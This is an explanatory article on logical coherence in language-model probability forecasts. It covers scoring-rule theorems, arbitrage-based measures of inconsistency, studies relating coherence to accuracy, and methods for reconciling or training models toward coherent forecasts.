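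Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved that every incoherent set of probabilities has a coherent alternative that gets a better total score however the events turn out. No coherent set has such an alternative. De Finetti had studied this question using the Brier score, and the 2007 theorem covers all continuous scoring rules that are proper, meaning that forecasters expect their best score when they state the probability they believe. With the Brier score, someone who believes 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.24 for saying 0.6 and 0.2425 for saying 0.65. If the penalty were the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), instead of the square of that gap, they would expect 0.48 for saying 0.6 and 0.47 for saying 0.65, so exaggerating would lower their expected penalty. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination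 Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) discusses versions of the theorem that don't require the total to be a sum of separate scores.

The guaranteed improvement is often small. Replacing incoherent probabilities with the nearest coherent set improves the total Brier score by at least the sum of the squared changes. In the example, each probability changes by 0.1, so the guaranteed improvement is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02.

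The theorem also doesn't identify the true probabilities. Only coherent pairs within about a percentage point of 0.5 and 0.5 are certain to beat 0.6 and 0.6. If the event's true probability is 0.9, the pair 0.9 and 0.1 would have an average penalty of 0.18. But that pair isn't certain to beat 0.6 and 0.6, because its penalty would be 1.62 if the event didn't happen.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that every number will improve. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical forecaster who gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The nearest coherent answer is 45% for both. If the true probabilities are 40% and 30%, the correction reduces the total squared error but changes the first estimate from 40%, which was right, to 45%.

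### Checking forecasts before the outcome

In 2023, Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed testing models for logical consistency when nobody can yet check their answers, as with forecasts about events years away. According to Paleka and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 contradicted themselves in the 2023 tests even on simple checks such as negation, but each type of check was scored differently, which made the results hard to combine.

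Paleka and colleagues scored ten coherence checks on one scale. They took questions from forecasting sites and news articles, had GPT-4o write logically related questions, and asked models each question in a separate call. One check compares answers to two wordings of the same question, and another tests whether answers satisfy the conditional rule, P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B).

Like Andrews and Sarkar, they measured a violation by the largest profit that an arbitrageur could guarantee by betting against the model's answers. Andrews and Sarkar cap the total stake, whereas Paleka and colleagues let the prices, which start at the model's probabilities, move as the arbitrageur trades. If the model gives p to an event and q to its negation, the guaranteed profit is:

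profit = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

For 0.6 and 0.6, the profit is −2 ln(0.98), or about 0.04. For 0.5 and 0.6, it is about 0.01, which the researchers chose as the threshold for failing a check. The sum of 0.89 and 0.01 also misses 100% by 10 points, but the profit is 0.057. One answer implies an 11% chance that the event won't happen and the other says 1%, which is proportionally a much bigger disagreement than between 50% and 60%.

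### Are more coherent forecasters more accurate?

Among the forecasters that Paleka and colleagues tested in 2024, those with fewer violations tended to have better Brier scores. The strength of the relationship varied by check.

| Measure | Correlation with Brier score, forecasting sites | Correlation with Brier score, news questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional rule | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
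| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Error rate on a general knowledge test | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The conditional rule may be more informative because it is harder to satisfy by accident. A forecaster who always answers 50% passes the negation check but fails the conditional check, since 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. The last row suggests that much of the overall relationship comes from better models being better at both tasks. The comparison included at most 14 forecasters, so the correlations are imprecise.

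In 2026, Andrews and Sarkar found a similar relationship among 15 models, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between guaranteed profit and Brier score on their stock questions. The models differed far more in coherence than in accuracy. Profits ranged from 0.2 to 20 cents per dollar staked, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in profit and 32 in Brier score. Ranking models by coherence can therefore take much less data than ranking them by accuracy, but the coherence ranking is useful only if the relationship also holds for the questions of interest.

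A correlation across models doesn't show that making one model more coherent would make it more accurate. Changes to the prompt can affect coherence for reasons that have little to do with knowledge. Andrews and Sarkar found that irrelevant details could make GPT-OSS-120B's answers about ten times as incoherent. Adding a news headline about the company also made its answers less coherent, even though a headline could contain useful information.

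Incoherence is a useful warning sign that an individual answer may be wrong. In Potash's tests, larger gaps went with larger errors. A contradiction can also show the minimum size of an error. Filbry and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, in separate chats, how likely Russia was to control at least 70% of Donbas at the end of October 2026, and how likely it was to control at least 75%. Gemini answered 60% and 80%. Controlling at least 75% can't be more likely than controlling at least 70%, so at least one of these answers is wrong by 10 points or more.

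Gemma 4 31B made the same mistake, with answers of 70% and 80%. Qwen2.5-32B gave Nvidia's stock a 30% chance of closing below $140 on some day in 2026 and a 60% chance of closing below $130. The researchers counted a violation if the probabilities of any two of a scenario's six nested events were in the wrong order, even slightly, so their count doesn't show how common large reversals like these are.

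### Correcting one rule at a time

Paleka and colleagues also tried to improve GPT-4o mini's forecasts by making them more coherent. Their program, ArbitrageForecaster, asks the model about related events and calculates the coherent probabilities that would earn an arbitrageur the largest guaranteed profit. It then returns the new probability for the original question. For an event and its negation, this means averaging the log-odds that the two answers imply for the event. If the model gives 50% to an event and 60% to its negation, the second answer implies 40% for the event, and the program returns 45%. It can repeat the process on forecasts it has already corrected.

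The table shows the results on news questions after four rounds of correction. Violations are average guaranteed profits, and lower is better in every column.

| Rule used for the correction | Violations of that rule, before and after | Violations of all ten rules | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036, 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Same answer to both wordings | 0.013, 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
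| Law of total probability | 0.015, 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

The program always reduced violations of the rule it used, but correcting for negation made the forecasts less accurate and less coherent overall. The other two corrections did slightly better on both, though Paleka and colleagues didn't consider the gains in accuracy reliable.

Correcting each forecast separately can create new contradictions. Suppose a model coherently gives A a 10% chance and "A and B" an 8% chance. It then gives "not A" 92% and "not both A and B" 80%, which imply 8% for A and 20% for "A and B". Averaging each stated probability with its implied one in log-odds moves A to 9% and "A and B" to 13%, so "A and B" is now more likely than A alone, which is impossible.

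The loss of accuracy may come from mixing in worse answers. Yuan and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 had a worse Brier score on negated questions (0.176) than on the original ones (0.152), although a coherent forecaster would score the same on both. If GPT-4o mini also did worse on negated questions, averaging the two answers could have hurt more than it helped.

Applying all ten rules at once would have been a better test, but one round takes 49 model calls per question. Four rounds would take 49⁴ calls, nearly six million, and cost about $2,500 per question even with this cheap model.

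### Reconciling forecasts by reading the reasoning

Yuan and colleagues developed a more successful method in 2026. For each forecasting question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote related ones of up to three kinds:

- the negation
- other outcomes that, together with the original, cover every possibility
- a series of nested events, such as winning by at least 1% or at least 5%

Each cluster had about seven questions on average, including the original. GPT-5.1 searched the web and answered each question separately, giving a probability and its reasons. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then read all the probabilities and reasons in the cluster and produced a new probability for each question.

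The researchers fine-tuned the smaller model on past questions to reduce, in roughly equal measure, the Brier score, rule violations, and the distance from GPT-5.1's original forecasts. They tested it on 1,587 questions published after the model's release. The Brier score fell from 0.152 to 0.138, an improvement of 9.3%.

The researchers also tested simpler methods and versions of their own method with one part removed. The table shows the change from GPT-5.1's original forecasts, so negative numbers are improvements.

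| Method | Brier score | Violations: negations and full sets of outcomes | Violations: nested events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Without the reasons | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Without the penalty for violations | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Ten runs of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| GPT-5.1 as the reconciler, with the reasons | −5.8% | −18% | −2% |
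| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Nearest coherent set | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to obey the rules, without the reasons | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

Most of the improvement in accuracy seems to come from the reasons rather than from coherence. When the smaller model wasn't given the reasons, its answers were still nearly as coherent, but they were only slightly more accurate than the originals. Removing the penalty for violations made the answers much less coherent but no less accurate. Replacing the related questions with repeated runs of the same question also made no clear difference to accuracy.

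These results help explain why the method did better than ArbitrageForecaster, which uses only the numbers and so can't take into account which of two conflicting answers has better support. If one forecast is based on a recent poll and the other on a general impression, a model given the reasons can keep the first and change the second. The newer method also handles all the relationships in a cluster together, so it is less likely to create one contradiction while fixing another. However, the two studies used different models and questions, so the comparison isn't controlled.

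The last two rows of the table don't contradict the theorem. The theorem guarantees that the nearest coherent set improves the total score for the whole cluster, but the researchers scored only the original questions. And when GPT-5.1 chose its own coherent probabilities, they weren't guaranteed to score better than the originals.

The full method has other limits. It handles only three kinds of relationship, and another model has to supply them. It also leaves some incoherence. Before reconciliation, an event and its negation typically missed 100% by about 22 points, and afterwards by about 7. For sets of three or more outcomes, the typical miss fell from 47 points to 15. (These figures are the square roots of the average squared errors, so they give large misses extra weight.)

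### Training for coherence

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, studied a different kind of incoherence. They told Llama-3.1-8B to answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one reply, so it could see its earlier answers. Those answers, like the invented patients in Falck and colleagues' test, shouldn't change the model's predictions on average, but the predictions drifted over roughly the first five answers before settling.

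The researchers reduced the drift by giving the model a few "seed" answers it had produced when asked the question normally, and by fine-tuning it to make its early predictions match its later ones. The fine-tuning didn't require the right answers.

Using both methods with five seed answers lowered the calibration error on all three sets of test questions, compared with asking the original model directly. The error fell from 11 to 7 percentage points on common-sense questions, from 13 to 8 on science questions and from 25 to 16 on general knowledge. Accuracy changed by no more than a point. But fine-tuning didn't always help, as the seed answers alone lowered the error further on general knowledge, to 13 points.

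Stable predictions can also be less accurate. Without seed answers or fine-tuning, the model's predictions stabilized after repeated answers, but its accuracy on common-sense questions was 50%, compared with 78% when asked directly. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that removing drift doesn't guarantee good calibration. Their method only compares predictions for the same question, so it doesn't address contradictions between related claims.

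*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes a more general form of training. Developers would generate sets of related events, ask a model for their probabilities, and penalize it by the profit an arbitrageur could guarantee by betting against those probabilities. They wouldn't need to know how the events turned out, so they could create as many questions as they liked. The penalty would be zero only if the whole set of probabilities was coherent, so this training would be more thorough than checking a few rules.

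A model could avoid this penalty by giving coherent but useless answers, so Andrews suggests using it alongside other training signals. Paleka and colleagues raise a similar concern about training on their checks.

Training for accuracy can improve coherence. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Chandak and colleagues in which training a model on the outcomes of forecasting questions reduced its violations of Paleka and colleagues' checks, though it wasn't trained on them. Yuan and colleagues' version without the penalty also became more coherent. There is much less evidence that training only for coherence improves accuracy, and the theorem gives little reason to expect a large gain when the contradictions are small.

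### Which remedy removes which error?

Users who can't retrain a model still have several options. They differ in cost and in the errors they can remove.

| Remedy | Cost | What it can remove | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging repeated answers | Several calls per question | Random variation | Any error that every run shares |
| Joint questioning | One longer call | Contradictions within that call | Contradictions with other conversations |
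| Dividing by the total | One call per possible answer | A total that is too high | A wrong order among the answers |
| Moving to the nearest coherent set | One call per related question | Every violation of the chosen rules | Doubt about which answer was wrong |
| Reconciling with the reasons | One call per related question, plus a trained model | Most violations and some factual errors | Errors that the reasons don't expose |

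Averaging repeated answers is the simplest remedy, and it improved accuracy almost as much as Yuan and colleagues' full method (the difference could be due to chance). In their tests, it worked much better on some contradictions than others, removing 76% of the squared error for negations but only 21% for sets of three or more outcomes. Averaging ten independent answers should remove 90% of the squared error that comes from random variation and none of the rest. So if the runs were independent, random variation caused about 85% of the error for negations but only about a quarter for the larger sets.

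Subadditivity would produce this pattern, in which pairs are right on average and larger sets are persistently off. But squared errors don't show direction, so the totals could have been too low instead of too high.

Joint questioning takes the least effort when someone already knows which questions are related. Dividing by the total suits questions with several competing answers, and it improved calibration in most of the trivia tests, but it needs a good list of alternatives. For software that must never act on contradictory numbers, moving the probabilities to the nearest coherent set is the safest choice because it enforces the chosen rules exactly.

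All of these remedies can leave a wrong answer in place. Suppose a model, in separate calls, wrongly gives a 90% chance that Sydney is the capital of Australia and a 30% chance that it isn't. The table shows the total squared error after each remedy, assuming that when the model is asked both questions together, it keeps its first answer of 90% and subtracts that from 100% to get the second.

| Remedy | Sydney is the capital | Sydney is not the capital | Total squared error |
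|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 30% | 1.30 |
| Nearest coherent set | 80% | 20% | 1.28 |
| Dividing by the total | 75% | 25% | 1.13 |
| Joint questioning | 90% | 10% | 1.62 |

All three remedies make the answers coherent but leave Sydney as the clear favorite. Joint questioning increases the error, because the model discards the more accurate of its two answers. Averaging wouldn't help either if the model repeated the mistake in every run. Reconciling the answers by reading the reasons could correct the mistake, but only if some of the reasons mentioned that Canberra is the capital.
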